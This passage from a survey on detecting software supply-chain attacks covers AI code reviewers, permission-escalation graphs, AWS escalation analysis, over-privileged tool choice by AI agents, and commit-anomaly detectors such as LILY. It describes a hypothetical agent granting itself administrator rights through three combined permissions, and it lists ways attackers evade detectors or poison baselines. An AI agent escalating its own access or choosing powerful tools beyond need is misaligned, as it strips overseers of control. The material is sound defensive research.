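Few projects write down such rules so clearly. *Code-Augur* (2026), which describes an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, notes that a codebase's security assumptions are usually implicit and scattered. It proposes recording them as checks in the code. Wang and colleagues left each tool's instructions unchanged, so PRWeaver does not show how much a written rule would improve detection.

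The reviewer needs this knowledge even more when the flaw is a missing check. In Chen and colleagues' tests, CodeRabbit identified the flaw in 13 of 17 cases where the unsafe behaviour was visible in the code. Where a necessary check was missing, it blocked 9 of 14 pull requests but identified the flaw in only 3. These were mostly ordinary vulnerabilities in single pull requests, but a missing check leaves no suspicious line to notice, whether an attacker or an honest developer left it out.

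### Does more context help?

Giving the reviewer more of the code and its history may not help detect a split attack, even though the evidence is spread over several changes. PRWeaver's results with whole series of changes are one reason for doubt, and several other studies have found that extra material can make AI reviewers worse.

*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) used 509 known vulnerabilities that involve more than one function to test four models, which saw the vulnerable function either alone or with related functions. When the functions it calls were added, the share that GPT-4.1 Mini recognised as vulnerable fell from 73.8% to 54.0%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at about 98%. However, every function in the test was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%. GPT-4.1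 Mini's fall could mean that the extra code confused it, or only that it became more reluctant to call anything vulnerable.

The effect also occurs with shorter inputs. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) had eight models review 100 pull requests and compared their findings with comments from human reviewers. All eight scored lower with the fullest context than with only a summary and the changed lines, although the fullest version was only about a quarter longer. Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.190 to 0.122 on a scale up to 1. The benchmark is weak evidence about attacks because it contains almost no security fixes and relies on a model as judge.

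Longer inputs and distraction by extra code could both contribute to these losses. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that longer inputs lowered the performance of five models by 13.9% to 85% on mathematics, question answering and coding, even when the models could find everything they needed. In an example from *Representation Matters* (2026), extra code led a model to examine a calculation in an unrelated routine instead of the relevant part of the program.

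A model can also miss a vulnerability because it is given too little context. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) examined three collections of vulnerable code and found that about half of the vulnerable functions were longer than 512 tokens (the units in which a model reads text). Several earlier studies had used models limited to that length, so the vulnerable part of a function may have been cut off.

Giving the reviewer the particular code that its judgment depends on matters more. CodeRabbit named the flaw in 16 of 24 cases where the evidence was in files that the pull request touched, but in none of the seven where it was elsewhere. Chen and colleagues also gave OpenAI's Codex agent three cases in which the evidence was in code that had a similar role to the changed code but no direct link to it. Codex could search the entire repository and blocked the change in four of six runs, but it never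 named the flaw.

PRGuard selects the code that calls the changed functions, along with similar functions that should have the same protections, and tests each suspected flaw against that evidence. Of 12 vulnerable changes that lacked a necessary check, GPT-5.5 blocked one when given only the changed lines and six with the full system. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from none to five, so each model still let at least half through. The full system also divides the review into stages and draws on a library of known kinds of flaw, so the added context may not account for all of the improvement.

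## Permissions that add up

Permissions can combine across several changes, as the parts of a split attack do. Administrators normally review one new permission at a time, but its effect depends on existing permissions, including those of other accounts.

### Three grants that make an administrator

Suppose the imaginary shop has a build job that turns help articles into web pages. In April, the shop's agent gets permission to edit the file that defines this job, because broken links keep stopping the job. In June, an engineer makes the job run under a role called site-maintenance, so that it can upload the finished pages. In August, another engineer lets that role change access policies, the rules for what each account and role may do, because a different job that runs under the same role has to withdraw access from former staff.

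| Grants in place | What the agent gains |
|---|---|
| April and June | It can publish help pages |
| April and August | It can edit a job that has no access to the policies |
| June and August | Nothing, because only engineers can edit the job |
| All three | It can give its own account any permission |

With all three grants, the agent can add a line to the help-page job that makes the agent an administrator the next time the job runs. The engineer who approves August's request reads about former staff, with no mention of the agent or the help pages. The order of the grants doesn't matter, because whichever comes last gives the agent the last permission it needs.

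A careful engineer might still reject August's grant when reviewing it alone, because few roles should be able to change access policies. Checking grants against a short list of such powerful permissions is useful, but other routes depend on permissions that look ordinary, such as the right to update a program's code.

### Effective permissions as a graph

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them, which mathematicians call edges. The nodes here are the shop's accounts, jobs, roles, files and policies. An edge runs from one node to another if whoever controls the first can act as the second or change what it does. The three grants form a single path:

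agent → help-page job → site-maintenance role → access policies

The first and last edges mean "can change", and the middle one means "can act as".

An account's effective permissions are everything it can reach by following edges. Let R(*a*) be the set of nodes that account *a* can reach, including *a* itself, and let P(*v*) be the permissions that administrators have assigned directly to node *v*. Then:

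Eff(*a*) = the union of P(*v*) over every node *v* in R(*a*)

An engineer who looks only at the agent's own entry sees P(*a*), which can be a small part of this total.

A single new edge can also affect many accounts at once. If 20 accounts can already reach a job, and a role leads to 30 resources, letting the job run under that role creates up to 600 new combinations of account and resource.

In *Privilege Graph*, Dacier and Deswarte use a graph of this kind, in which an edge means that anyone who can acquire one set of permissions can also acquire another. Checking whether a user can gain a forbidden permission then means searching for a path. Recording links also takes far fewer steps than listing every permission each user might gain. In one of their examples, each user in a chain can obtain the next user's right to read certain files. If there are 100 users who can each read 1,000 different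 files at the start, building the full list would take 4.95 million steps, while recording the links would take 99.

An account that reaches the access policies can use its permissions to add new edges to the graph, so a defender has to consider what the graph could become. An agent that can edit its own permission settings effectively has every permission those settings can grant.

### Why no general test exists

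Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether an algorithm could always work out what a set of permissions might become. They modeled permissions as a table called an access matrix, with a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects have columns too, because one subject can have rights over another. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object.

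Commands change the table. Each command checks for certain rights and then runs a fixed series of steps, which can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. For example, one command checks that a user owns a file and then gives another user the right to read it.

A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not already contain it. Many leaks are intentional, as when an owner shares a file, so the researchers suggest removing trusted subjects from the table before testing it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could leak a particular right.

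Harrison and his co-authors proved that this question is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. They did so by building a permission system that imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

1. Each square of the tape is a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order.
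2. The symbol on a square is a right that the subject has over itself.
3. The machine's current state is another right of this kind, and it belongs to the subject for the square that the machine is reading.
4. Commands reproduce the machine's moves by deleting the old symbol and state and adding the new ones. If the machine moves past the last square, the command creates another subject.
5. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state.

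Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach its final state. An algorithm that always answered the safety question could make that prediction, so no such algorithm can exist.

Despite the proof, Harrison and colleagues stress that the question may still be answerable for a particular system or class of systems. They describe an algorithm for systems in which every command has only one step. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found a faulty assumption in a proof about these systems and corrected it. Few real systems are so simple, since even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two steps.

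Real systems also have limited storage, so they cannot create subjects forever. An algorithm can then always answer the question in principle, but it may take too long. Harrison and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete for systems that cannot create anything, so solving it probably takes exponential time, and adding a few more accounts could multiply the work.

Sandhu (1991), in *Expressive Power of the Schematic Protection Model*, explains that an algorithm can answer the question if commands never delete anything and each checks only one right. If commands can check two rights, the question is undecidable even without deletion, and most practical systems need commands that check at least two.

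Sandhu's own model avoids much of the difficulty by sorting subjects and objects into types and specifying which types of subject can create which others. The safety question is decidable if no chain of creation leads back to the type that started it. The shop could apply this by letting its agent create test accounts that cannot create further accounts.

### The take-grant model

Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 for which the safety question takes only linear time, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*. Instead of allowing any command, the take-grant model has fixed rules for changing a graph of permissions. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four:

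- **Take:** a subject with the "take" right over a node can acquire any right which that node has.
- **Grant:** a subject with the "grant" right over a node can give it any right that the subject has.
- **Create:** a subject can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can delete some or all of its own rights over a node.

If every node is a subject, testing whether an account can obtain a right only requires checking that another account has it and that a chain of take and grant edges connects the two. The edges can point in either direction, because cooperating accounts can pass rights through a new node.

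For example, suppose the agent has only the grant right over a build job, and the job has a right that the agent lacks. The agent creates a new node with take and grant rights over it, and gives the job the grant right over that node. The job then grants its right to the node, and the agent takes that right from the node.

The conditions are more complicated when some nodes are passive objects, such as files, but the time needed to check them still grows only in proportion to the number of nodes plus edges.

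The model gains this speed by giving administrators less control. Under Snyder's rules, a subject with the grant right over another node chooses which rights to pass on, and an administrator cannot restrict that choice. Dacier and Deswarte therefore go too far when they describe this as a choice between granting every right and granting none. The model also cannot express a rule that a second person must approve a grant. If the shop had such a rule, an analysis that ignored it would report routes that the rule blocks.

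The basic test also assumes that every subject cooperates. Snyder therefore defines a stricter test for theft, in which the original holders of a right may not grant it. They can still help the thief in other ways, for instance if someone tricks them into granting access to something else. Snyder also shows how to calculate the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to spread.

That number could help the shop decide which routes to close first. A route that needs only the agent is more urgent than one that requires three engineers to make mistakes. The help-page job would not stop an attack, because it runs whatever its file contains.

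### TAC and the five kinds of escalation

*TAC* (Hu and Khurshid, 2023) applies the graph approach to Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform. Hu and Khurshid reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and identified five ways to gain permissions. They recorded these as 219 templates, each listing the operations that can pass permissions from one kind of entity to another.

| Kind | How someone gains permissions | Example | Templates |
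|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Asking the platform to grant them | An account attaches a new policy to itself | 15 |
| Delegation | Using one entity to get permissions granted to another | An account updates a deployment template, which changes a program's role | 149 |
| Inheritance | Linking to an entity that already has them | An account adds itself to a group | 6 |
| Code execution | Running code with another entity's permissions | An account replaces the code of a cloud program | 42 |
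| Credential takeover | Creating or resetting another entity's login details | An account makes a new access key for someone else | 7 |

The shop's agent would first use code execution to edit the help-page job, and the job would then use a request to change the agent's permissions. A tool that models only one of these two kinds of step would miss the route.

TAC starts with an account that the defender does not trust and a permission that it should not gain. It represents each possible transfer of permissions as an edge that is on or off:

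1. TAC ignores every permission except the target and those that could switch on an edge.
2. It copies permissions along all the edges that are on, and repeats this until nothing changes.
3. It looks for permissions that would let the untrusted account switch on another edge. If there are any, it applies them and copies permissions again.
4. If the account obtains the target permission, TAC reports the steps that led there.

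The copying always finishes because the number of permissions is finite and each pass can only add permissions to a node. In contrast, the proof by Harrison and colleagues relies on commands that can create new subjects indefinitely.

The 2019 Capital One breach, which exposed more than 100 million customer records, followed such a path. Hu and Khurshid describe an attacker who controlled a server whose role could take on a second role, which could read the stored data. An engineer who looked only for roles with direct access to the data would have missed the server's role.

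Hu and Khurshid compared TAC with three existing tools on 500 synthetic configurations, 31 small public examples and two real configurations from a cloud security company. This comparison comes from a 2026 revision of their paper.

| Tool | Missed, synthetic | Missed, public | Missed, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0% | 0% | 0 of 2 |
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | 2 of 2 |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | 2 of 2 |
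| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | 2 of 2 |

PMapper follows only chains of users and roles, so it misses delegation, code execution and credential takeover. Pacu looks for 21 known patterns, and Cloudsplaining's list is similarly limited. Both real configurations contained routes of at least five steps. TAC took less than a second in most cases and at most 40 seconds on the largest real configuration.

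The perfect detection rate probably overstates how well TAC would do elsewhere. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini generated the synthetic cases from AWS documentation and known attack techniques, and the templates also come from that documentation. The public examples are independent but have only two or three entities each. Two real configurations are too few to estimate a detection rate, although they show that the earlier tools can miss long routes. AWS keeps adding operations, so someone has to keep the templates up to date.

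Every test case contained an escalation, so the tests could not measure false alarms on safe configurations. Hu and Khurshid argue that TAC raises no false alarms, because it reports an escalation only when it finds a complete path whose steps would all work. However, a working path may be intentional. The shop's administrators need to change policies, and some deployment tools may need to too. Engineers would have to decide which paths are acceptable before TAC could block the others automatically.

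A second version of TAC is for outside auditors whose customers do not want to reveal their full configuration. It queries the customer about whether particular entities have particular permissions, and the customer can decline to answer. With up to 100 queries, it missed 27% of the synthetic escalations, about the same share as Cloudsplaining missed with access to the full configuration. It found both real escalations with at most 60 queries.

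Hu and Khurshid suggest running the full version on every commit that changes access settings. In the shop, it would check August's request together with the April and June grants, and could block the change before the agent gained any new access. Other tools automatically compare the old and new policies.

### Permission creep

Permissions often accumulate without an attacker. In permission creep, people grant access for good reasons and nobody removes it when the need ends. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that connect AI agents to outside tools, describes a typical pattern in which developers request more access for new features, but the permissions remain after they retire those features.

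*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) measured excess permissions in 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs called functions on demand. The study compared the permissions each function's code needed with those in its policy. In 47.7% of the applications, the policy granted more than the code needed. The average application had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55.

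Wildcards, which grant a group of permissions at once, account for much of that gap. A single wildcard for Amazon's file storage service covers 106 actions. The average therefore doesn't describe a typical application well, especially since more than half had no measured excess. Policies for individual functions had an overprivilege ratio of 3.60, compared with 95.94 for policies that covered every function in an application.

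Yeboah-Duako and Datta found that 18.8% of the applications had unneeded permissions that could help an attacker gain more access. But they examined public code, not the activity of running systems, so their figures may not match those in a company's private accounts. They also used a single snapshot, so they could not distinguish permission creep from policies that were too broad from the start.

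Permissions can even grow without any change by the organisation that uses them. In December 2021, AWS accidentally added the right to read stored files to a ready-made policy for its support service. The policy was meant to give access only to information about those files. Customers would not have found the change by reviewing every commit in their own repositories.

The usual remedy is to remove unused permissions. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) recommends regular checks with an AWS tool that shows when someone last used each policy. The tool can also write a narrower policy based on recent activity, but this policy may be too strict. For example, it might omit an emergency recovery permission that the shop needs only once every two years.

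Removing unused permissions would not prevent the shop's three-grant escalation, because all three permissions are in regular use. The agent repairs the help-page job, that job uploads pages, and the other job withdraws access from former staff. Giving the two jobs separate roles would block the escalation and let both keep working.

### When agents choose more power than they need

Studies of excessive permissions in AI agents often measure which tools the agents choose, so their results can't be compared directly with counts of unused permissions. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks they could complete with a less powerful tool. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 chose unnecessarily powerful tools less than 10% of the time, but most of the models did so often enough to matter. Many agents switched to more powerful tools after a failure, which is a concern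 for operations agents because they spend much of their time dealing with failures.

*FORTIS* (2026) studied why agents do this in ordinary use, with no attacker involved. Some chose a riskier tool because it required fewer details, even when they had all the details the safer one needed. Others chose a broad tool for a request with several targets when they could have used a narrower tool on each target. In the shop, an agent asked to restart three servers might use a command that controls every server. Agents also chose a more powerful tool because a safer one lacked an optional feature.

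*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that telling agents how much power each tool has reduced premature use of overly powerful tools by half to two thirds in larger models. In most models, though, it mainly delayed the choice of those tools until the standard ones had failed. The paper concludes that organisations still have to enforce limits on access.

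In a user study, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that the familiar problem of people granting too much access persists with AI agents, although users became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes. The researchers also built a model that predicts a user's decisions. It was 94.4% accurate when highly confident, but only 66.9% accurate overall for users with no permission history. A model that predicts these decisions accurately will also reproduce users' excessive grants.

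### Telling an attack from permission creep

The graph cannot show whether someone planned a dangerous route, because the same edges can result from an attack or from careless administration. Engineers can learn more from the history of each grant by checking whether the original fault was real, whether fixing it required the new permission, and who requested that permission. If one person requested several grants that all lead towards the payment data, the pattern deserves investigation even if the reason for each grant sounds plausible.

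A genuine fault does not rule out an attack, because an attacker can cause the fault and poison telemetry to make broader access look like the obvious fix. The engineer who approves that access may have no malicious intent.

Records of what accounts did are stronger evidence. If the help-page job has only built and uploaded pages, the shop can probably just separate the roles. If the job has also changed the agent's permissions, engineers need to find out what led the agent to do that and check everything it did afterwards. Removing August's grant would not be enough, because the agent may already have created another account with permissions of its own.

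## Outlier analysis of commits and program behaviour

The baseline in outlier analysis can describe how people make changes (who edits which files, and when) or what the program does when it runs. The forged PHP commits of 2021 were unusual in both ways. The first one arrived at about 6 a.m., whereas the last 20 commits by the developer named as its author had all come after 6 p.m. (Ganz, Ashraf and colleagues, 2023, *Detecting Backdoors in Collaboration Graphs of Software Repositories*). The commit also gave PHP the new behaviour of running code that a stranger had put in a web request.

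### The rules of Anomalicious

Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Anomalicious*, described a tool of the same name that uses a project's commit history and public GitHub data but never examines the code itself. It checks each commit against seven rules. A commit breaks a rule if:

1. It changes sensitive files, such as build scripts and configuration.
2. The author has worked on the project before, but not on most of these files.
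3. The author has worked on the project before, but other people wrote most of the earlier changes to these files.
4. It adds an unusual number of files and touches none that the author mainly maintains.
5. Several measures of its size are unusual, such as lines added, files renamed or types of file changed.
6. The author's record in the project is too thin or too poor to justify trust, for example because they made most of their commits on one day.
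7. It belongs to a pull request that the project rejected.

A measure of a commit's size counts as unusual if it is more than two standard deviations from the average for either the project or the author. Shree's *Can You Trust the Commit?* gives the example of a 2,000-line commit, which is unusual in a project where 20 lines is typical but not for an author who usually changes 1,500.

Honest developers often break one rule, so Anomalicious flags a commit only when the share of rules it breaks reaches a threshold. Gonzalez and colleagues tested it on 15 repositories infected with malware, where it found the malicious commit in eight (53.33%) and flagged 114 of 2,347 commits, or about 5%. In a separate test on 100 JavaScript projects with no known malicious commits, it flagged under 1% of commits in 56 projects and under 5% in 99.

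The two tests also used different thresholds. To be flagged, a commit had to break half the rules in the JavaScript projects, but only a third in the infected repositories. One of the eight detections was a commit that added a backdoor to event-stream, a popular JavaScript package. Its author counted as trusted, but it changed two sensitive files and more files than usual for that author. This broke exactly a third of the rules, so the stricter threshold would have missed it. Gonzalez and colleagues also chose each threshold by trying several on the same repositories, so both results are probably better than a new project would get.

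Octopus Scanner caused 13 of the 15 infections. This malware infects a developer's computer and adds itself to their projects, so the harmful commits came from the developers' own accounts. All seven commits that Anomalicious missed had trusted authors.

### Later work on commit metadata

Ganz and colleagues replaced the fixed rules with a neural network that learns normal patterns of collaboration. They represented each project as a graph that links commits to developers, files, functions and branches. The network maps each commit to a point in a mathematical space, placing normal commits near a common centre, and flags any that lie too far from it. Because real backdoors are scarce, the researchers trained the network partly on artificial anomalies, such as copied commits with a different author, time or message.

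They tested this system on 19 repositories with real backdoors and found 15 of them, while their own version of Anomalicious found five. Six of the 15 were in repositories with only one commit, where there was no history to compare. In the eight largest projects, the new system found four backdoors and Anomalicious found two. The new system's misses included two backdoors that maintainers had planted in their own projects, minimap and The Great Suspender.

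The false-alarm rates are harder to interpret. Ganz and colleagues report 0.70% of commits for their system and 3.96% for Anomalicious, but weighting their per-project rates by the number of commits gives about 2.3% and 8%. If every project counts equally, their system does slightly worse than Anomalicious, at 10.75% against 9.77%, because it flagged half or more of the harmless commits in three very small projects.

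An attacker who takes over an account can copy its owner's working hours more easily than their way of writing. Ravich and Fire (2026), in *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*, trained a model on 398,505 Linux kernel commits to recognise from the code and commit message when two patches have the same author. Given one pair of patches by the same person and one by different people, the model rates the first pair as more alike about 93% of the time. The detector built on this model compares each commit with earlier ones under the same name and ranks the least typical first.

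Without further training, the detector placed both forged PHP commits in roughly the top 1% of the review queue. Ravich and Fire also tested it on ForceMemo, a 2026 campaign in which attackers added malware to repositories under other people's names. The detector could score 28 of the forged commits, and the typical one ranked second in its repository's queue, behind one harmless commit.

Comparing a commit with its author's usual coding style can expose an impostor, but it would not have helped with Jia Tan, who was not impersonating another developer. It also misses a harmful patch from a repair agent misled by a bug report, because the agent writes that patch in its usual style. A developer who starts using a coding agent may trigger a false alarm because the style of their commits suddenly changes.

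### Unusual does not mean malicious

Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, searched XZ Utils and 19 similar projects for contributors who behaved like Jia Tan. One search looked for fairly new contributors who had merged their own pull requests without review. Another looked for people who had written a large share of a project's commits in a small part of its history. Each search returned four of about 2,000 contributors, Jia Tan and three who were legitimate.

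One of the legitimate contributors appeared in both lists and looked more suspicious than Jia Tan by some measures. This person had merged 43 of their own pull requests without review, starting two months after their first contribution, while Jia Tan had merged 24, starting after ten months. The contributor had become the project's main maintainer after meeting the previous one in person, which the commit data could not show. Nealon also chose the search criteria knowing what Jia Tan had done, so the searches may miss an attacker who behaves differently.

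*Anomalicious* contains similar examples. Its tool flagged 34 of the 8,978 commits in Angular.js, a framework for building websites. Most updated dependencies, build tools or documentation, work that developers do only occasionally and often in unfamiliar files. In two of the infected repositories, the tool also flagged commits that removed the malware, since removing malware can be as unusual as adding it.

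Individual signs can also be misleading in the XZ case. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* compares Jia Tan's commits with those of Lasse Collin, the original maintainer. Jia Tan changed an average of 132 lines per file, compared with Collin's 47, and the largest changes came around the time of the backdoor. The final malicious commits arrived at unusual hours, but so had some harmless ones a year earlier. The paper suggests that several signs changing together could justify a closer look at particular files, but does not test how often this would cause false alarms.

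### How LILY compares two versions of a program

A program's behaviour gives evidence that does not depend on its author's reputation. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents LILY, a tool that looks for behaviour a change has introduced. It builds on fuzzing, in which software generates many inputs and runs a program on them, usually to find crashes. The fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new parts of the code and varies it, so it can explore much more of the program than random guessing would.

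LILY records each input's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things like open a file, start another program or use the network. The set of call types that one input causes is its profile. The order and number of calls do not matter. LILY works as follows:

1. A fuzzer tests the version already in use and saves the inputs that reached different parts of the code.
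2. When a new version arrives, LILY runs the saved inputs through it and records their profiles. These are the normal profiles for the new version.
3. The fuzzer generates further inputs for the new version, for ten minutes in the main tests.
4. LILY records the profile of each input that the fuzzer keeps. If it exactly matches a normal profile, LILY treats the input as safe.
5. If it doesn't match, LILY runs the same input through the old version. If the old version produces the same profile, LILY again treats the input as safe. Otherwise, it raises an alarm.
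6. LILY traces which changed lines the input ran and which lines made the unusual system calls, and puts them in a report with the input itself.

In notation, *S* is the set of saved inputs, and P<sub>new</sub>(*x*) and P<sub>old</sub>(*x*) are the profiles of input *x* on the two versions. The normal profiles are N = {P<sub>new</sub>(*s*) : *s* in *S*}. LILY raises an alarm if:

P<sub>new</sub>(*x*) is not in N, and P<sub>old</sub>(*x*) ≠ P<sub>new</sub>(*x*)

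### Why an alarm needs both conditions

The backdoored version of the file-transfer server vsFTPd listens for a network connection and starts a command-line program when the fuzzer puts the trigger, a text smiley, in the user name. None of the saved inputs causes this combination of system calls, so it is abnormal for the new version. The old version doesn't produce it either, because it treats the smiley as part of an ordinary user name. LILY therefore raises an alarm and points to seven of the 1,407 lines that differ between the two releases.

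Suppose an honest developer changes the server so that it writes every connection to a log file. Most inputs now have a profile that the old version never produced. A detector that looked only for new behaviour would raise an alarm. LILY would not, because the new version also writes to the log when it processes the saved inputs, so this behaviour counts as normal.

The second condition prevents false alarms about rare behaviour that the old version already had. The server might start a helper program for one command that none of the saved inputs uses. If the fuzzer finds that command while testing an unrelated patch, the command's profile looks abnormal. LILY then runs the command on the old version, gets the same profile and raises no alarm.

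Kokkonis and colleagues measured the effect by running LILY on harmless changes with one condition at a time.

| Condition for an alarm | False alarms, commits | False alarms, releases |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal for the new version | 14% | 20% |
| Absent from the old version | 10% | 58% |
| Both | 0.2% | 4.3% |

Looking only for new behaviour works especially badly for releases, because each one combines months or years of changes.

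### What LILY caught in tests

Kokkonis and colleagues tested LILY on 13 open-source programs, using 432 safe and 13 backdoored commits, and 50 safe and 50 backdoored releases. They ran each case 20 times because fuzzing depends partly on chance. LILY detected the backdoor in 90% of runs on commits and 83% of runs on releases. It caught every backdoor in at least one of the 20 runs, but a project that tests each commit only once should expect a detection rate of about 90%.

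Detection varied with the quality of the harness, the code that feeds the fuzzer's inputs to a program. LILY caught the libpng backdoor in 16 of 20 runs on a commit but in only 31 of 80 runs on releases, some of which had early, less thorough harnesses.

The false alarms came from a few changes. The 0.2% false alarm rate for commits is 17 of 8,640 runs, and all 17 involved seven of the 432 commits. Twelve of the 17 occurred in PHP, on large merges that combined many scattered changes. For releases, 40 of the 43 false alarms came from two versions of one sound library.

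Only three of the 13 backdoors were real, those in PHP, vsFTPd and ProFTPD (another file-transfer server). The other ten were synthetic, and all 13 came from a benchmark that the same researchers helped build. They conclude that LILY would probably have stopped the three real attacks. This is plausible, since they reproduced all three, but it is weaker evidence that LILY would stop an attacker who knows that a project uses it.

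### What LILY cannot see

LILY reports only differences between versions, so it cannot find a backdoor that is already in the code. Kokkonis and colleagues recommend first auditing the existing program with ROSA, their earlier tool, which often needs several hours and produces several false alarms per program.

Fuzzing also misses backdoors in code that its inputs never reach. In 337 commits that changed code, the fuzzer reached an average of about 32% of the lines it could have tested. Every backdoor in the test was somewhere the fuzzer could reach, so the 90% detection rate is optimistic for backdoors placed elsewhere. If a backdoor were equally likely to be in any changed line, the rate might be closer to 30%. With modern harnesses, however, the fuzzer reached nearly all the changed code.

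A backdoor that requires a secret cryptographic key, like the one in XZ Utils, would remain inactive however good the harness was. Some harmful behaviour also looks normal to the operating system. In the imaginary shop, the trojan patch treats one discount code as proof of payment. If the checkout normally contacts a bank before marking an order as paid, an order without that contact might have an unusual profile. But if customers can also pay entirely with gift cards, some harmless orders already have the same profile. LILY also can't test a change to the shop's access policies, because there is nothing to run.

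Kokkonis and colleagues consider several ways that attackers might try to evade LILY, and suggest countermeasures:

- **Skipping the test.** Maintainers can often bypass CI checks, so the code-hosting platform could run LILY as a separate service and notify everyone involved of any alarm.
- **Keeping the fuzzer away from the harmful code.** Coverage reports can show that new code is going untested. Better harnesses and occasional longer runs at random would also make such code harder to hide.
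- **Adding the backdoor in stages.** When the researchers repeated the PHP attacker's two attempts, LILY detected both additions in 80% of runs and raised no false alarm at the removal in between.
- **Imitating normal system calls.** The harmful code would have to match a complete normal profile every time it ran. Kokkonis and colleagues consider this difficult but cannot rule it out.

An attacker might also corrupt the saved inputs over several versions so that the harmful profile becomes part of the baseline.

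An attempt to evade detection can itself be a warning sign. In July 2023, seven months before the backdoor was added to XZ, Jia Tan disabled a feature in the project's fuzzing builds, and the backdoor later used that feature. A maintainer who required a second review of any change that reduced testing would have had a reason to question this one.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose one commit in 10,000 contains a backdoor, and LILY has the detection and false-alarm rates from its commit test:

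- True alarms: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9
- False alarms: 9,999 × 0.002 = about 20
- Share of alarms that are real: 0.9 ÷ 20.9 = about 4.3%, or one in 23

More generally, if *p* is the share of commits that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

*pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With LILY's rates, the result depends heavily on *p*.

| Malicious commits | Share of alarms that are real |
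|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.3% (1 in 23) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% (1 in 223) |

Nobody knows the true value of *p*, but it is surely much lower than in most tests. In LILY's commit test, 233 of the 250 alarms (93%) were real because about one commit in 34 contained a backdoor. In daily use, a maintainer would find that a much smaller share of alarms were real.

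When attacks are this rare, the false-alarm rate matters more than the detection rate. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would increase the chance that a flagged commit is malicious only from one in 23 to one in 21, while halving the false-alarm rate would increase it to about one in 12. If LILY applied only the first of its two conditions, it would raise about 1,400 false alarms in 10,000 commits.

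### What a maintainer should do with an alarm

An alarm that raises the chance of a backdoor from one in 10,000 to one in 23 is strong evidence, even though most such alarms are false. It justifies holding the change back until someone has looked at it, but not accusing the author or banning their account. Nealon similarly advises people who investigate unusual contributors not to presume malicious intent.

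The number of false alarms to review depends on the project. SQLite, a widely used database, has received about 1,300 commits a year since 2016. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, a project of that size would have two or three false alarms a year. PHP receives about 4,700 commits a year, and LILY's false-alarm rate there was 1.7%, which would mean about 80 a year. Gonzalez and colleagues note that GitHub contributors already feel overwhelmed by notifications, and someone who has dismissed dozens of false alarms may also dismiss an alarm about a malicious commit.

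The time each check takes therefore matters as much as the number of checks. LILY's reports on backdoored releases averaged between one and 12 lines per program, even when the releases differed by more than two million lines. The reports also included an input that triggered the behaviour, which a maintainer can run to see what happens. Anomalicious shows which rules a commit broke, but the maintainer still has to read the whole commit to find out whether it is harmful.

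Ganz and colleagues argue that such checks are worthwhile if a project spends less on them for each backdoor it finds than a missed backdoor would cost. In their example, a check takes two hours at $25 an hour and a breach costs about $1,400. With one real alarm in 23, a project would spend about $1,150 on checks for each backdoor it found, so checking would barely save money. But $1,400 is a very low estimate for software that runs on millions of machines, and a short report should take much less than two hours to check.

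The same reasoning applies to deciding when to review every commit. Of 10,000 commits, LILY would leave about 9,980 unflagged, with a one in ten chance that the backdoor is among them. At $50 each, reviewing the unflagged commits would cost about $500,000, or $5 million for each additional backdoor found. That might be reasonable for the Linux kernel but not for the shop. This estimate also assumes that a reviewer always recognises a backdoor, which is doubtful.

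A project can use alarms to decide where to concentrate its reviewers. Participants in the summit that Rahman and colleagues describe regarded review by two people as a basic safeguard but found it hard to apply at scale. A project could require a second reviewer only for commits that LILY flags or that rank high in a queue like Ravich and Fire's. Using both detectors this way would catch more attacks than either alone but would also raise more false alarms.

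Requiring both detectors to agree would cut false alarms but also miss more attacks. The two kinds of detector can make the same mistakes, so false alarms may fall by less than it seems. Most of LILY's false alarms on commits came from large merges, and the false alarm that Ganz and colleagues chose to examine in detail was also a merge.

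## Slow drift and corrupted baselines

Legitimate behaviour changes as traffic grows and developers take on new work, so a detector's baseline has to change too. Even LILY recomputes its normal profiles for each software version. Many detectors therefore keep learning after deployment, and an attacker who supplies some of their training data can shift the baseline until harmful behaviour looks normal. Unlike telemetry poisoning, which can succeed with one convincing log entry, this attack needs many entries, and every one of them can be an accurate measurement.

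### How a moving baseline misses a slow rise

Suppose a trojan patch makes the imaginary shop's checkout copy customer data to an outside server. A detector tracks how much data the checkout sends out each day, normally 20 gigabytes. Copying everything at once would cause an obvious jump, so the patch copies slightly more each day.

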